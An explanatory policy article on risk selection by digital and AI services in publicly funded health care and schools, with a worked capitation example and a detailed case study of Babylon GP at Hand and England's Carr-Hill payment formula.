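# Risk selection by AI and digital services in publicly funded health care, insurance and schools

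## How taking the cheapest users unbalances a shared budget

Risk selection is any process, intended or not, that leaves a provider with users who cost less or more than it is paid for them. Economists have studied it most closely in health insurance, but it can arise wherever a public body pays providers per person or per visit and the people they serve differ in cost, as patients and pupils do. Selection that brings a provider users who cost less than it is paid for them is usually called cream-skimming.

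The problem is sharpest in pooled provision, where a service draws on a common budget and its low-cost users help to pay for its high-cost users. Examples are a tax-funded family doctor and a school that receives the same sum for every pupil. Digital services have entered both fields, at first with doctors and teachers working online and more recently with AI doing part of the work, and they tend to suit people with simple needs. If they draw those people away, and an average payment leaves with each of them, the old provider is left with the expensive users and too little money to look after them. This can happen even if nobody behaves badly and the new service is very good.

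### A practice with 10,000 patients

An imaginary general practice has 10,000 patients. Of these, 6,000 are mostly healthy and cost £80 a year each, while 4,000 have lasting illnesses and cost £280 each. The total is £1.6 million a year, an average of £160 per patient. The public payer uses capitation, a fixed payment per registered person per period, whatever that person uses, and sets it at £160 a year. The practice breaks even because it makes £80 on each healthy patient, or £480,000 in total, which covers the £120 it loses on each ill patient.

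The subsidy from low-cost to high-cost users does not appear on any bill or budget line. Governments create the same arrangement by law in competitive health insurance markets. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* (van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues, 2022) explains that when insurers must accept all applicants and charge everyone the same premium, predictable profits on low-risk people have to cover predictable losses on high-risk people. This arrangement is vulnerable because every provider would do better with more low-risk people. *Physician payment methods* (Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen, 2014) describes how a doctor's income under capitation grows with the number of patients and not with the care each receives. The doctor therefore gains financially by accepting relatively healthy patients and turning the others away or referring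 them elsewhere, which the literature calls dumping.

A digital service opens and 3,000 of the healthy patients register with it. Suppose it is no more efficient than the practice and also spends £80 on each. It receives £480,000, spends £240,000 and keeps £240,000. The old practice now has 7,000 patients, an income of £1.12 million and costs of £1.36 million, a shortfall of £240,000. The payer spends the same as before, and no patient gets more care. This £240,000 is a selection transfer, meaning money that moves from the pool to a provider because its users are cheap to serve, not because it works more efficiently.

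Society gains nothing from the transfer, so money spent pursuing it is wasted. Van de Ven and colleagues call competition for low-risk members a zero-sum game among insurers. They also describe a worse possibility, in which an efficient insurer with costly members must charge more than an inefficient one with healthy members, and can go bankrupt while its competitor grows.

Raising the flat payment is a poor remedy. The old practice would need about £194 per patient to cover its costs, and the payer would have to pay the digital service the same amount for patients who cost £80 each. The payer would spend about £343,000 more a year, and about £103,000 of that would go to the digital service, which already had a surplus.

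### How a provider comes by cheap users

The 3,000 patients could have reached the digital service by three routes, and its accounts would look the same in each case.

Some risk selection is deliberate. *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice*, a 2013 comparison of health systems in the Americas, lists techniques that include selective advertising, exclusions for existing illnesses, and delayed visits for patients with high needs. Panturu, van Kleef and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for the Design of Risk-Adjustment Models*, cite American orthopaedic surgeons who were paid a fixed price for each joint replacement and excluded patients whose weight or poorly controlled diabetes made complications likely. They also mention opening a new practice in an affluent suburb as another way to select patients. In 2010, Sweden began letting private clinics open wherever they liked. Isaksson,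 Blomqvist and Winblad (2016), in *Free establishment of primary health care providers*, compared the neighbourhoods of all 1,411 Swedish health centres and found that the newer ones were in areas with fewer older people living alone and fewer single parents. The researchers found no significant differences in income, education or unemployment, and judged the harm to equity relatively minor.

Regulators usually respond to deliberate selection with open enrolment, a duty to accept every applicant on the same terms. This stops refusals, but an insurer can still let the quality of one treatment decline. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the insurer only needs to know that people with a certain disease bring in less than they cost. It can then avoid contracts with the doctors who have the best reputation for treating that disease, without knowing which individuals are expensive.

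Users also sort themselves by how much care they need. A healthy person risks little with an insurance policy that has a high deductible (the sum a patient pays before the insurer pays anything), and someone who sees a doctor once a year gives up little by consulting an unfamiliar one on a phone. A provider can encourage this self-selection or merely benefit from it. Providers also self-select. Panturu and colleagues note that when a payment scheme is voluntary, providers with healthy patients have the most reason to join, and that they can gain from it without changing anything they do.

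For AI, the most important form of risk selection is selection by capability, where a service handles only simple cases. Schneider (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Primary Care Doctors and Patients*, a talk to California's public pension fund, names five functions of primary care: first contact, continuity over the years, attention to the whole person, coordination with other care, and fitting care to the patient. A service for coughs and rashes provides only first contact, so other providers must supply the rest from the payments for the patients who remain with them. Open enrolment does little to prevent this, because a service can register everyone and still be of hardly any use to a person with three chronic diseases.

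A simulation of profit-driven providers suggests that patient selection is easy to misread. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), refusals of both simple and complex patients fell as profit came to matter more. The gap between the two refusal rates widened mainly because the providers accepted simple cases more readily. When refusing became costly, they delayed complex patients instead. The providers were model agents, not clinics, but a regulator who counted only refusals would have missed the delays.

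### Separating the transfer from the saving

The example so far has assumed that the digital service is no cheaper to run than the practice. If its cost falls to £20 a patient because software handles most tasks, its surplus under the flat payment of £160 rises to £420,000. Of this, £180,000 comes from efficiency, because the 3,000 patients would have cost £80 each at the old practice and the service saves £60 on each. The other £240,000 is the same selection transfer as before. It would therefore be wrong for the company to present the whole surplus as the reward of efficiency, or for a critic to call all of it skimming.

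Risk adjustment raises or lowers the payment for each person according to predicted cost. If the payer gives £80 for a healthy patient and £280 for an ill one, the digital service receives £240,000, spends £60,000 and keeps £180,000. The old practice receives £1.36 million, which is what its remaining patients cost. This removes the transfer, while the digital service keeps its cost advantage. Panturu and colleagues state the general principle that payment should compensate a provider for differences it cannot control, such as how ill its patients are, but not for those it can influence, such as how well it works.

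Real formulas are much cruder than two exact prices. Isaksson and colleagues found that in 2013, 18 of the 21 Swedish counties adjusted capitation for age, 16 for social and economic circumstances and only ten for recorded health. Old people cost more on average, but many are well, and a clinic that attracts those patients still profits. This is residual selection, which means selection on cost differences that the formula does not capture. In the imaginary practice, suppose half of the "healthy" patients cost £40 and half cost £120. The payer gives £80 for each, which is right on average. A service that attracts the 3,000 cheaper patients, and treats them at the same cost as the practice would, gains £120,000, and the practice loses the same amount.

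Adding diagnoses to the formula narrows such gaps but also makes it possible to profit by upcoding, which means recording extra or more serious diagnoses to raise the payment. Van de Ven and colleagues report that no scheme now in use fully compensates insurers for the differences between their members. They propose that a common fund also reimburse part of the actual spending on the most expensive people. This gives insurers less reason to avoid those people, but also less reason to keep their costs down.

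The payer could instead replace capitation with payment per visit, a fixed fee for each consultation and nothing for registration. Rudmik and colleagues say that fee-for-service, the broader family of such payments, gives doctors equal reason to accept cheap and costly patients, but this holds only if the fee matches the work. If a healthy patient makes two visits a year at £40 each and an ill one makes five at £56 each, the average visit costs £50. With a £50 fee, every simple visit earns £10 and every complex one loses £6. When the 3,000 healthy patients leave, the transfer is £60,000, a quarter of what it was under flat capitation. But a digital service that can hold a consultation for £10 earns £40 on each extra one, needed or not, and the payer no longer has the cap on its bill that capitation provides.

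### Costs that stay behind

When a patient leaves, the old practice saves less than the £80 assumed so far, because the building, reception desk and records system cost about the same for 7,000 patients as for 10,000. Suppose £40 of the practice's cost per patient is such overhead. When 3,000 people leave, £120,000 a year of overhead is left unfunded. Overhead that stays with the old provider when users and their funding leave is called stranded cost. Researchers have measured it in school districts that lost pupils to charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently.

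Perfect risk adjustment does not help, because the payment for a healthy patient includes a share of the practice's overhead, and the practice loses that share when the patient leaves. Stranded cost also reduces the saving to society. The old practice saves only £120,000 when the 3,000 patients leave, and the digital service spends £60,000 on them, so society saves £60,000. Without stranded cost it would have saved £180,000. If the digital service had been no cheaper than the practice, society would have been £120,000 worse off.

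| Payment and costs | Digital service | Old practice | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat £160; digital cost £80 a head | +£240,000 | −£240,000 | £0 |
| Flat £160; digital cost £20 | +£420,000 | −£240,000 | £180,000 |
| £80 or £280 by type; digital cost £20 | +£180,000 | £0 | £180,000 |
| By type; digital cost £20; £40 overhead stays | +£180,000 | −£120,000 | £60,000 |
| Flat £160; digital cost £20; £40 overhead stays | +£420,000 | −£360,000 | £60,000 |

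The payer's bill is £1.6 million in every row, so any saving goes to the digital service until the payer lowers its rates. Unlike the selection transfer, stranded cost can shrink. The practice can give up a floor or share its reception with a neighbour, which moves the real saving back towards £180,000. If the payer covered all of the remaining stranded cost in the meantime, the practice would have no pressure to cut it, but if the payer covered none, ill patients would wait longer while the practice pays for a building sized for people who have left.

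### When losses feed on themselves

A provider in deficit may cut its service, and a worse service may drive away more of the people who can easily leave. In private insurance, this cycle works through prices. When healthy members leave, the average cost of the remaining members rises, the insurer raises the premium, and the next healthiest members leave. *Selection in Health Insurance Markets and Its Policy Remedies* (Geruso and Layton, 2017) describes markets that unravel with soaring premiums, and at least one generous insurance plan has collapsed in this way.

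Patients of the imaginary practice pay no premium, so a deficit can drive them away only by making the service worse. After the first departures, the practice is short by £240,000, or £34 for each remaining patient (leaving overhead aside). If it cuts evening appointments and another 1,000 healthy people leave, the deficit grows to £320,000, or £53 for each remaining patient. Once all the healthy patients have left, it is £120 for each.

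The circle often stops well before the pool unravels completely. Hendren's lecture slides *Adverse Selection* (2023) give the condition for complete unravelling, which is that nobody is willing to pay the pooled cost of the people who want insurance more than they do, and who are therefore likely to be riskier. If enough low-risk people value the pool above that cost, it survives. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reviews a decade of evidence, in which costly people were more likely to be insured in some markets but not in others, and in a few markets were less likely to be. For a clinic, patients' attachment plays the role of willingness to pay. Some healthy patients will stay because they know the doctor or expect to be ill one day.

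Bad service also drives out ill patients, which slows the practice's decline. Under a flat payment, each ill patient who leaves makes the practice £120 better off, but the loss moves to wherever they register next. *Patient dumping, outlier payments, and optimal healthcare payment policy under asymmetric information*, a 2016 analysis of fixed hospital payments, describes refused patients converging on particular hospitals, especially public ones. Paying by patient type largely prevents the decline, because a healthy patient's departure then costs the practice only that patient's contribution to fixed overheads.

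### Leaving and complaining

When users leave, a service can lose useful critics as well as money. The economist Albert Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay on his 1970 book of the same name, distinguished two responses to a service in decline: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and complaining or organising others to complain. Hirschman thought economists had favoured exit and undervalued voice, which gives managers far more detail about what is wrong. If the people most able to press for improvement are also the first to go, the service loses its best critics when it most needs them. His example was the British National Health Service, whose defenders opposed giving cheaper medicines and laboratory tests to people who used private doctors, because they wanted educated, vocal middle-class patients to stay in the service as critics.

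The main qualification is that a credible threat to leave can make a complaint count. Parents who have never dared to criticise a school may do so once they can take their child, and the funding, elsewhere. *Paying for prevention in clinical practice*, a 2015 paper on how to pay doctors, notes that under capitation a dissatisfied patient who switches takes income away, which gives the doctor a reason to keep patients content. In the imaginary practice, though, this works only for healthy patients, because the practice loses £120 a year on an ill patient and has no financial reason to mind if that patient threatens to leave.

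Hirschman also observed that people with nowhere else to go may voice their complaints with special energy, and the chronically ill may well be such people. The patients who cost least to treat are not always the most vocal. A healthy thirty-year-old who never visits the practice was probably not complaining about its waiting times.

The evidence is mixed on whether people push less for improvement when they can leave. Mann and Rogers's research on urban parents, as summarised by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, found that even the most committed entered the school lottery every year rather than spend time campaigning for their neighbourhood school. But *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021) found that, in public health services, the number of alternatives made no difference to how much people complained. A provider that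 responded to complaints did raise satisfaction and reduce the wish to leave. It seems safest to treat a loss of pressure for improvement as a real possibility in schools, where parents have years to press for change, and as a weaker one in a clinic that people rarely visit.

### What AI could change

Most of the digital services that researchers have been able to study rely on human staff. A doctor on a video call still takes ten minutes, so costs rise with each patient and the service must recruit to grow. With AI, a service can add patients at less extra cost and with less recruitment.

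If the cost of a simple case falls to nearly nothing, the company's surplus under a flat £160 payment approaches £480,000, half of which is transfer. Payment by type removes the transfer, but setting the rate for a healthy patient is a harder problem. At £80, the company keeps the whole benefit of the software. At £20, the payer saves £360,000 a year on the 6,000 healthy patients, but the old practice loses £60 on each of the 3,000 who stayed, a new deficit of £180,000. Separate rates for the two kinds of provider would protect the practice, but the payer would then spend four times as much on one healthy person as on another because of where each had registered. Shryock (2026), in *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*, reports that Caroline Pearson, who heads a non-profit institute that evaluates health technology, believes whether AI lowers costs will depend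 on payment models, not on the technology itself.

The old practice carries more stranded cost if patients leave quickly, because overhead takes time to cut. Suppose it can reduce its annual overhead by £30,000 each year. If the 3,000 patients leave in equal groups over four years, it carries £120,000 of stranded cost in total. If they all leave in one month, it carries £300,000 before its overhead has fallen far enough. A company that has to hire doctors is unlikely to take on that many patients in a month, but one that relies on software might.

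AI also improves predictions of who will cost little. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) applies such methods to insurance claims. A payer could use the results to make its formula more accurate, but providers and insurers can use them too. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) warns that insurers with finer estimates could divide people into ever smaller pools, until those with complex conditions share one only with each other and cannot afford the premium. A ban on pricing by risk prevents this, but insurers can still look for people who cost less than the formula pays. Private plans in the American Medicare programme have long profited from doing so. Panturu and colleagues note that the payer's formula must use data available for everyone and be acceptable to all the parties. A company's private model does not have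 to meet these requirements, though the payer may hold more data.

Prediction may be the least important of these changes, because a service that can treat only simple cases will end up with cheap patients even if it doesn't predict anyone's costs.

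## Babylon GP at Hand and the English payment formula

In 2017 Babylon, a London health technology company, partnered with a general practice in Hammersmith and Fulham, in the west of the city, and began offering NHS care through a smartphone app. The service, GP at Hand, was free to patients, and the NHS paid for them by capitation, using the same formula as for other practices. *The Effect of 24/7, Digital-First, NHS Primary Care on Acute Hospital Spending*, a 2021 study by Winward, Patel and colleagues, reports that the patient list grew from about 3,000 in November 2017 to more than 100,000, and that from August 2020 it was the largest of any British practice. Most of the patients were healthy young adults, like the 3,000 who left the imaginary practice. Yet Babylon lost money on them, and it left the UK in 2023.

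More than a hundred GPs, most of them working from home, gave the consultations by video or telephone. They were available at any hour, and patients usually spoke to one within two hours of a request. The automated part of the service was a symptom checker. Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues (2020) report in *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* that almost as many patients had used the telephone as video. Patients who needed an examination travelled to one of a handful of clinics.

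### One practice for the whole of London

English practices traditionally took patients from a catchment area around the surgery. In January 2015 new rules let people register further away, so that they could have a doctor near work or their children's school. According to NHS England's *Digital-First Primary Care* (2019), a consultation paper on the rules, practices had recorded 7,065 out-of-area registrations by April 2015 and 126,821 by April 2019. Nearly three-quarters of practices still had none.

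GP at Hand used the rule to enrol people from all over London at its one practice in Hammersmith and Fulham, provided they lived or worked within 40 minutes of one of its clinics. Nobody can be registered with two NHS practices at once, so each new patient had to leave their old practice, and the capitation payment moved with them.

A practice has no duty to visit out-of-area patients at home. GP at Hand patients who lived far from a clinic and needed a home visit had to ring the national 111 helpline, which found them another NHS provider. Babylon also encouraged people who needed frequent face-to-face appointments, or who had trouble travelling, to register elsewhere. People who were frail or often ill could see that the service was not meant for them, so Babylon did not have to refuse anyone.

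NHS England estimated that the missing home visits were worth between 72p and £2.93 per patient a year, out of an average payment of £89.88, and judged the sum too small to be worth deducting. The estimate is fair as an average across all patients, but the people who need home visits are mostly old and ill, and the lack of visits gave them a strong reason to stay with their existing GP practice.

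### What the 2019 evaluation found

The NHS commissioned an independent evaluation, published in May 2019. The researchers sent an online survey to 23,073 patients, of whom 1,452 (6.3%) replied. They compared the answers with those of Londoners in the national survey of GP patients, matched on age, work, long-term illness and other characteristics. They also interviewed 36 current or former patients and 14 members of staff, and analysed routine NHS data.

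With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence on how patients as a whole felt about the service. The researchers also had no information on what patients consulted about, their health afterwards or where the GPs referred them. They could not see staff costs or how much work each doctor did, because those figures were commercially confidential.

There is much less doubt about who joined. Salisbury and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the evaluation's survey at the polling company Ipsos MORI, report that 94% of registered patients were under 45 and only 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% over 70 in an average English practice. Winward and colleagues found a similar pattern in NHS registration data. In 2019/20, 95.9% of GP at Hand's patients were between 20 and 59, compared with 62.6% in the rest of North West London. GP at Hand's patients also had substantially fewer long-term conditions,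 apart from asthma, than people of the same age and sex.

They nevertheless saw doctors often. The evaluation put the average at about 4.3 consultations a year, above the national figure for their age group. In the survey, 47% said they used GP at Hand more regularly than their previous practice and 8% said less. Most (71%) rated the care better than at their old practice, mainly because it was quick and convenient and the doctors gave them enough time.

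Many patients also left. Roland (2019) reports in *General practice by smartphone*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, that a quarter of new patients went back to a conventional practice, many within two weeks. NHS England found that 12% of Londoners who changed practice returned to their old one within a year, and that the rate was more than three times as high for those who had joined digital services. Some may not have realised that the app would replace their own doctor, but the figures do not include people's reasons for leaving.

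### How the Carr-Hill formula sets the payment

The largest part of a practice's NHS income is the global sum, a capitation payment that the Carr-Hill formula divides among practices. The formula dates from 2004 and is named after Roy Carr-Hill, the University of York health economist who led the research behind it. It gives each practice a need index, where 1.00 represents the average patient in England. A practice with 10,000 patients and an index of 0.90 receives the money for 9,000. *General practice funding in England* (Pettigrew, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula's elements, which would affect a practice like GP at Hand in different ways.

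| Element | What the formula uses | Effect on a young, fast-growing London list |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Typical consultation length and need for home visits in each group | Lowers the payment |
| Care homes | Number of patients in nursing or residential homes | Adds almost nothing |
| New patients | 46% extra for each patient in the first year | Raises it sharply |
| Health needs | Long-standing illness and deaths before 65 in the local area | Depends on the area, not the patient |
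| Staff costs | Private-sector pay in the area | Raises it |
| Rurality | Higher costs of serving country districts | Adds nothing |

London practices also receive a supplement outside the formula. The workload figures come from surveys of GPs in 1992/93 and the records of 240 practices between 1996 and 2002, before smartphone consultations were possible.

The formula's main omission is the health of the individual patient. Salisbury and colleagues point out that it adjusts for a patient's age and sex and for the health of the area, but not effectively for differences between individual patients. This leaves room for residual selection, because a practice receives the same payment for two 30-year-old women on the same street even if one has severe diabetes.

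The extra payment for new patients exists because people tend to consult more in their first year with a practice. Across England, about 18% of patients registered with a new practice in the year before the 2019 consultation, so the payment usually applies to a small part of a practice's list, but it applied to most of GP at Hand's. Winward and colleagues' figures show that the formula gave the service a need index of 1.00 in 2018/19, when the average for North West London was 0.93. The NHS therefore paid more per head for GP at Hand's list of young adults than for the usual mix of ages at nearby practices.

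The premium is very probably the reason. NHS England says that GP at Hand grew from around 5,000 to around 33,000 patients in 2018/19. If 28,000 of the 33,000 patients were new, the premium raised the payment by about 39%, and the index would have been roughly 0.72 without it. In 2019/20 the average list was nearly twice as long as the year before, so about half the patients were new, and the index fell to 0.90. Without the premium it would have been 0.74, almost the same as the year before.

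At £89.88 per patient, the difference between 0.72 and 1.00 is about £25 a head, or about £800,000 a year on a list of 32,000. Part of this money paid for real work, but GPs who replied to the consultation said most of the work for a new patient falls in the first three months, when the practice summarises the medical notes and sets up checks for long-term conditions. Few of GP at Hand's patients would have needed much of this work.

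### Did GP at Hand skim the cream?

Roland wrote that NHS arrangements had "allowed a private company to cream off fit young patients". Defenders of the service gave three replies, each partly right.

One argument was that the formula already pays less for the young. That is true, and an underlying index of 0.72 would have been a substantial discount. But the premium cancelled the discount while the service was growing fastest, and the age weights do not account for some young people being healthier than others. Salisbury and colleagues note that GP at Hand's patients had below-average hospital admissions and outpatient visits for their age and sex even before they joined, so the app cannot have caused the difference. However, Roland mentions that they had previously made heavy use of urgent NHS services.

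The second reply, from the evaluators themselves, is that these patients did not generate less work, because they consulted more than other people their age. This is a good answer to the claim that Babylon was making easy money, but a poor one to the claim that other practices lost out, because their loss depends on how much work the patients made before they moved. Suppose a young man saw his old GP twice a year and then used the app four times a year. His old practice lost a patient who cost little to treat, and Babylon gained a fairly expensive one. The selection transfer still left the pool, but Babylon spent it on extra consultations rather than keeping it as profit. It is impossible to say whether those consultations met real needs or were merely convenient without knowing what they were about.

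The third reply was that the patients came from many practices, so no single one lost much. North West London had 357 other practices, with an average of about 6,900 patients each in 2019/20. Even if all of GP at Hand's roughly 60,000 patients had come from those practices, each would have lost about 168 on average, or 2.4% of its list. At an index of 0.72, that is around £11,000 a year in formula income, and the practice would also have had less work to do. The patients came from a much wider area, though practices with many young professionals must have lost more than the average.

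No study seems to have followed the accounts of the practices that these patients left, so the harm to those practices remains an estimate. It was probably small at the size GP at Hand reached. But Roland warned about what would happen if the model became widespread, and the third reply does not address that, because a loss of 2.4% is tolerable only while one company, rather than ten, is doing this.

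### The hospital-cost study

If quick access to a GP kept people out of hospital, the NHS might have saved more on hospital care than it lost through selection. Winward and colleagues tested this with data they obtained through freedom of information requests. The data covered the cost of acute hospital care for 2.43 million people at 358 practices in North West London in 2018/19, and for 2.54 million the year after.

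GP at Hand's patients were bound to cost less because of their age, so the researchers divided each practice's hospital spending by its number of "weighted" patients, a figure that allows for need. They used three NHS weightings: the Carr-Hill formula, the formula for sharing out money for core services among local commissioners (the bodies that buy hospital care), and a version of the commissioners' formula that used the actual ages and home areas of GP at Hand's patients.

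| Weighting | GP at Hand's need index, 2018/19 | Hospital cost below regional average, 2018/19 | Same gap, 2019/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted core services | 0.50 | 12% | 15% |
| Core services | 0.66 | 31% | 35% |
| Carr-Hill | 1.00 | 54% | 51% |

Hospital spending is the same in every row, and only the estimate of what these patients should have cost changes. The Carr-Hill formula treated them as average patients in 2018/19, largely because they were newly registered, so their low hospital costs look like a very large saving. The formula isn't meant to estimate hospital costs, and the researchers put less trust in that result. The gap between expected and actual spending shrinks as the weighting fits the patients better. A weighting that accounted for each person's illnesses might shrink it further or remove it.

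The researchers tried to allow for selection by adjusting the service's costs upward by 12%, because the independent evaluation had found that people who joined GP at Hand were already using some hospital services less than a matched group. This adjustment covers only the differences that the evaluation measured. The researchers had totals for each practice but no data on individual patients, and they acknowledge that they could not examine what caused the lower costs.

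The paper declares that all four authors worked for Babylon and held share options in it. The figures are still usable because the spending data came from the NHS, but this conflict of interest is a reason to rely on the most cautious of the three results, a gap of 12% in the first year that only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Easier access to GPs may have prevented some hospital visits, but the study does not show that it did, and healthier patients would have produced the same pattern.

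### The bill in Hammersmith and Fulham

A patient's GP registration also determined which local commissioner, then called a clinical commissioning group (CCG), paid for their hospital care. Hammersmith and Fulham CCG therefore became responsible for every patient on GP at Hand's list, including people on the other side of London. When the service expanded to Birmingham in 2019, the CCG became responsible for patients there too.

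The CCG's budget did not keep up with the growth in the borough's registered population. NHS England admitted that it had not explicitly adjusted the funding of the affected CCGs for the growth in 2018/19. In its response to the consultation that September, it called the borough's increase "unprecedented" and said it would undermine the CCG unless funding was transferred before the next round of allocations.

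Acute hospital care for GP at Hand's app patients cost £8.6 million in 2018/19 and £15.9 million in 2019/20. Most of these patients lived in other CCGs' areas, so most of this was a new expense for Hammersmith and Fulham. Mental health care, community services and prescriptions were additional expenses.

This was mainly a problem of timing. The CCG had gained healthy people, and it would have benefited financially if their full budgets had arrived with them. NHS England decided to move money from the patients' home CCGs according to age and sex, but conceded that this might not fully reflect the patients' lower needs. If their hospital use was about 12% below what age and sex predict, roughly an eighth of the hospital money would have been a selection transfer, this time from the CCGs that had lost patients to the one that had gained them.

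### The 2019 decision to split the list

NHS England considered abolishing or capping out-of-area registration but rejected both options because they would restrict patients' choice of GP. It decided instead that once a practice had 1,000 out-of-area patients in another CCG, those patients would move automatically to a new local contract with the same provider. The CCG where they lived would then hold the budget for their care, and the provider would normally have to open premises there within a year.

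Based on September 2019 figures, only one digital provider would have crossed the threshold, and it would have needed 16 new contracts. The next closest practice had 403 patients in another CCG. Digital Health News' *New patient list rules are a ‘significant undertaking’ for digital providers* reports that Babylon, which then had about 60,000 patients, expected to need 17 new contracts.

Babylon accepted the threshold but wanted the contracts to cover larger areas. It argued in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that more than 80% of its consultations needed no in-person care. If 1,000 patients each had five appointments a year, about 1,000 of the 5,000 would take place in the clinic, or some 20 a week, which Babylon said was too few to staff a clinic for. The arithmetic is correct and shows that the rule would have cost Babylon a good deal. Whether that was a drawback depends on how much one thinks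 a digital practice should spend on patients who need to see a doctor in person.

Under the decision, practices would still receive the same amount for out-of-area patients as for local ones, and the 46% premium would stay. NHS England had proposed to pay the premium only for patients who remained for six to twelve months, but GPs objected that this would hurt student practices and inner-city surgeries, where up to 40% of patients change in a year. The Royal College of GPs suggested withholding it only when a patient moved to a digital provider. NHS England replied that it could not distinguish digital providers from others in its payment systems, and that the difference would fade as ordinary practices went online. It said it would review the premium in 2021.

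The split would therefore have dealt with the lag in hospital budgets and the distance between patients and their local services, but it would not have changed how much a healthy thirty-year-old was worth to a practice. NHS England did want new digital providers to make their lists resemble the local population, and 75% of those who answered its online survey agreed. But one charity pointed out that the list would depend on who chose to register, and the British Medical Association (BMA) was wary of any rule that might lead a practice to turn people away to keep its list representative.

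NHS England planned to apply the rule from April 2020, after a change in the regulations. By then the pandemic had arrived and ordinary practices were also moving to telephone and video. There seems to be no public record of the NHS splitting GP at Hand's list. When the Birmingham clinic closed in 2022, it had 5,000 patients, five times the threshold, yet Pulse still described the commissioner for North West London as the host of Babylon's GP contract. The rule had apparently not taken effect there, two and a half years after the planned date.

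A July 2025 regulation gave commissioners the simpler power to require approval for out-of-area registration. They can use it before a large bill arrives, whereas the 2019 plan would have taken effect only after 1,000 people had moved. But like the 2019 plan, it controls how far a practice can spread, not what the practice earns from each patient.

### The review of the formula

Changing what a practice earns means changing the Carr-Hill formula, and the NHS has twice passed up the chance. A 2007 review recommended replacing the formula's measures of illness and early death with a measure of health deprivation. In 2016 an advisory committee proposed a new formula with deprivation weights and more recent workload data from GPs' electronic records. The NHS adopted the 2016 formula for dividing money among commissioners but not for paying practices. Pettigrew and colleagues think the NHS probably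 feared destabilising the practices that would have lost income unless the government added a lot of money.

The government began a third attempt in October 2025, when it asked the National Institute for Health and Care Research for an "overall recommendation" on replacing the formula, as Pulse's *Further details of GP funding review remit revealed* reports. In February 2026 a minister said that the first phase should finish in March, according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026). Any new formula would then need technical modelling, a ministerial decision and consultation with the BMA's GP committee. In June an MP asked when the findings would appear, according to Beyond the Vote's *Parliamentary question to the Department of Health and Social Care* (2026). In August 2026 Pettigrew and colleagues were still waiting for the findings, and ministers had not announced a new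 formula.

Money is again the obstacle to reform. Pulse's *Unclear whether deprived area GP funding increase will come at cost* reports that GP leaders said they had heard the reform might have to be cost neutral, though the health department said it was too early to say. If it is cost neutral, any extra funding for some practices will have to come from others.

The review's main aim is to get more money to poor areas, and the case for that is strong. Nuffield Trust's *Fairer funding for general practice in England* (2024) calculates that practices in deprived areas receive 9.8% less per patient than those in affluent areas, after allowing for need. But a deprivation weight might do little about risk selection by a service like GP at Hand. Salisbury and colleagues say that two-thirds of its patients lived in more affluent areas, while Winward and colleagues' figures indicate that they lived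 in slightly more deprived areas than the North West London average. A healthy young professional renting in a poor part of London would also bring in the deprivation supplement, which would make them a more attractive patient than before.

A weight for each patient's own illnesses would be more useful. Pulse's *Carr-Hill GP formula should be updated to reflect morbidity and deprivation* describes such a proposal, from a study in the British Journal of General Practice. It would replace the workload element with weights for illness and deprivation, and raise workload payments by 11.6% so that the change need not be funded entirely from other practices' income. Payments that depend on diagnoses encourage upcoding, as they have in American Medicare. The new-patient premium could be easier to fix. If most of the extra work falls in the first three months, the NHS could pay a fixed sum for registration,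 with more for patients who arrive with long-term conditions. But in 2019 NHS England thought that separating the administrative work from the clinical work would be too complex.

### Why cheap patients did not make Babylon rich

Babylon opened in Birmingham in 2019, where commissioners limited it to 2,600 patients in the first three months, Pulse reported. In October 2022 it announced that it would close the service at the end of November, and 5,000 people had to find another GP. Lind, in *Babylon exit shows NHS general practice is no easy picking*, quotes the company's explanation that the venture was not "financially viable". She also recalls that its chief executive, Ali Parsa, had warned in May 2022 that Babylon lost money on every NHS patient. The contracts it gave up that autumn brought in less than 1% of its British revenue, so Birmingham did not cause the company's failure. In 2023,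 after months of financial trouble, Babylon sold its British clinical business to eMed Digital Healthcare, Pulse reports. By then GP at Hand had about 100,000 patients in London.

The number of appointments GP at Hand provided helps explain how a practice with such healthy patients made a loss. Winward and colleagues report that in 2019/20 it provided 23% more appointments per weighted patient than the national average. Since the formula counted each of its patients as 0.90 of an average patient, it provided about 11% more appointments per person than the national average, although only about 1% of its patients were 60 or over. The average practice received £155 per patient that year from all NHS sources. If costs rise in line with appointments, the additional appointments cost Babylon £36 per weighted patient, and it would have had to provide each appointment about 19% more cheaply than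 other practices to break even. There is little sign that it could, since its GPs saw fewer patients in a four-hour shift than most GPs in conventional practices, and it also had to pay for the app, the advertising and the night-time service.

Winward and colleagues present the extra appointments as a benefit to the NHS, because under capitation the provider bears their cost. This is true as long as the provider can afford it. If the provider had been paid per visit, as Swedish app doctors were, the public payer would have covered the extra appointments.

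Babylon could have selected patients and still lost money, because a company can attract people who were cheap for their old practices and spend more on them than it receives. The losses also don't prove that such patients can never be profitable. Babylon was growing quickly with investors' money, and Salisbury and colleagues wondered in 2020 whether services of this kind were deliberately running at a loss to win market share. Parsa did not say in his remark how much of the loss came from seeing patients and how much from building the business. The evidence does count strongly against the simplest charge, that Babylon collected the payments for healthy people and did hardly anything in return.

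The patients in Birmingham could go back to other practices, which would have received the new-patient premium for taking them. The NHS therefore paid the premium once when people joined Babylon and again when Babylon left.

GP at Hand's loss is the finding that applies least well to AI, because it came from the cost of doctors' time. If software had handled half of the consultations at almost no cost, the expense per weighted patient would have fallen from £191 to about £95, on the same rough assumption that costs follow appointments. A loss of £36 per weighted patient would have become a surplus of about £60. The patients, the formula and the effect on other practices would not have changed. Part of the surplus would have been a reward for efficiency, but it would also have included the selection transfer that Babylon spent on doctors' time.

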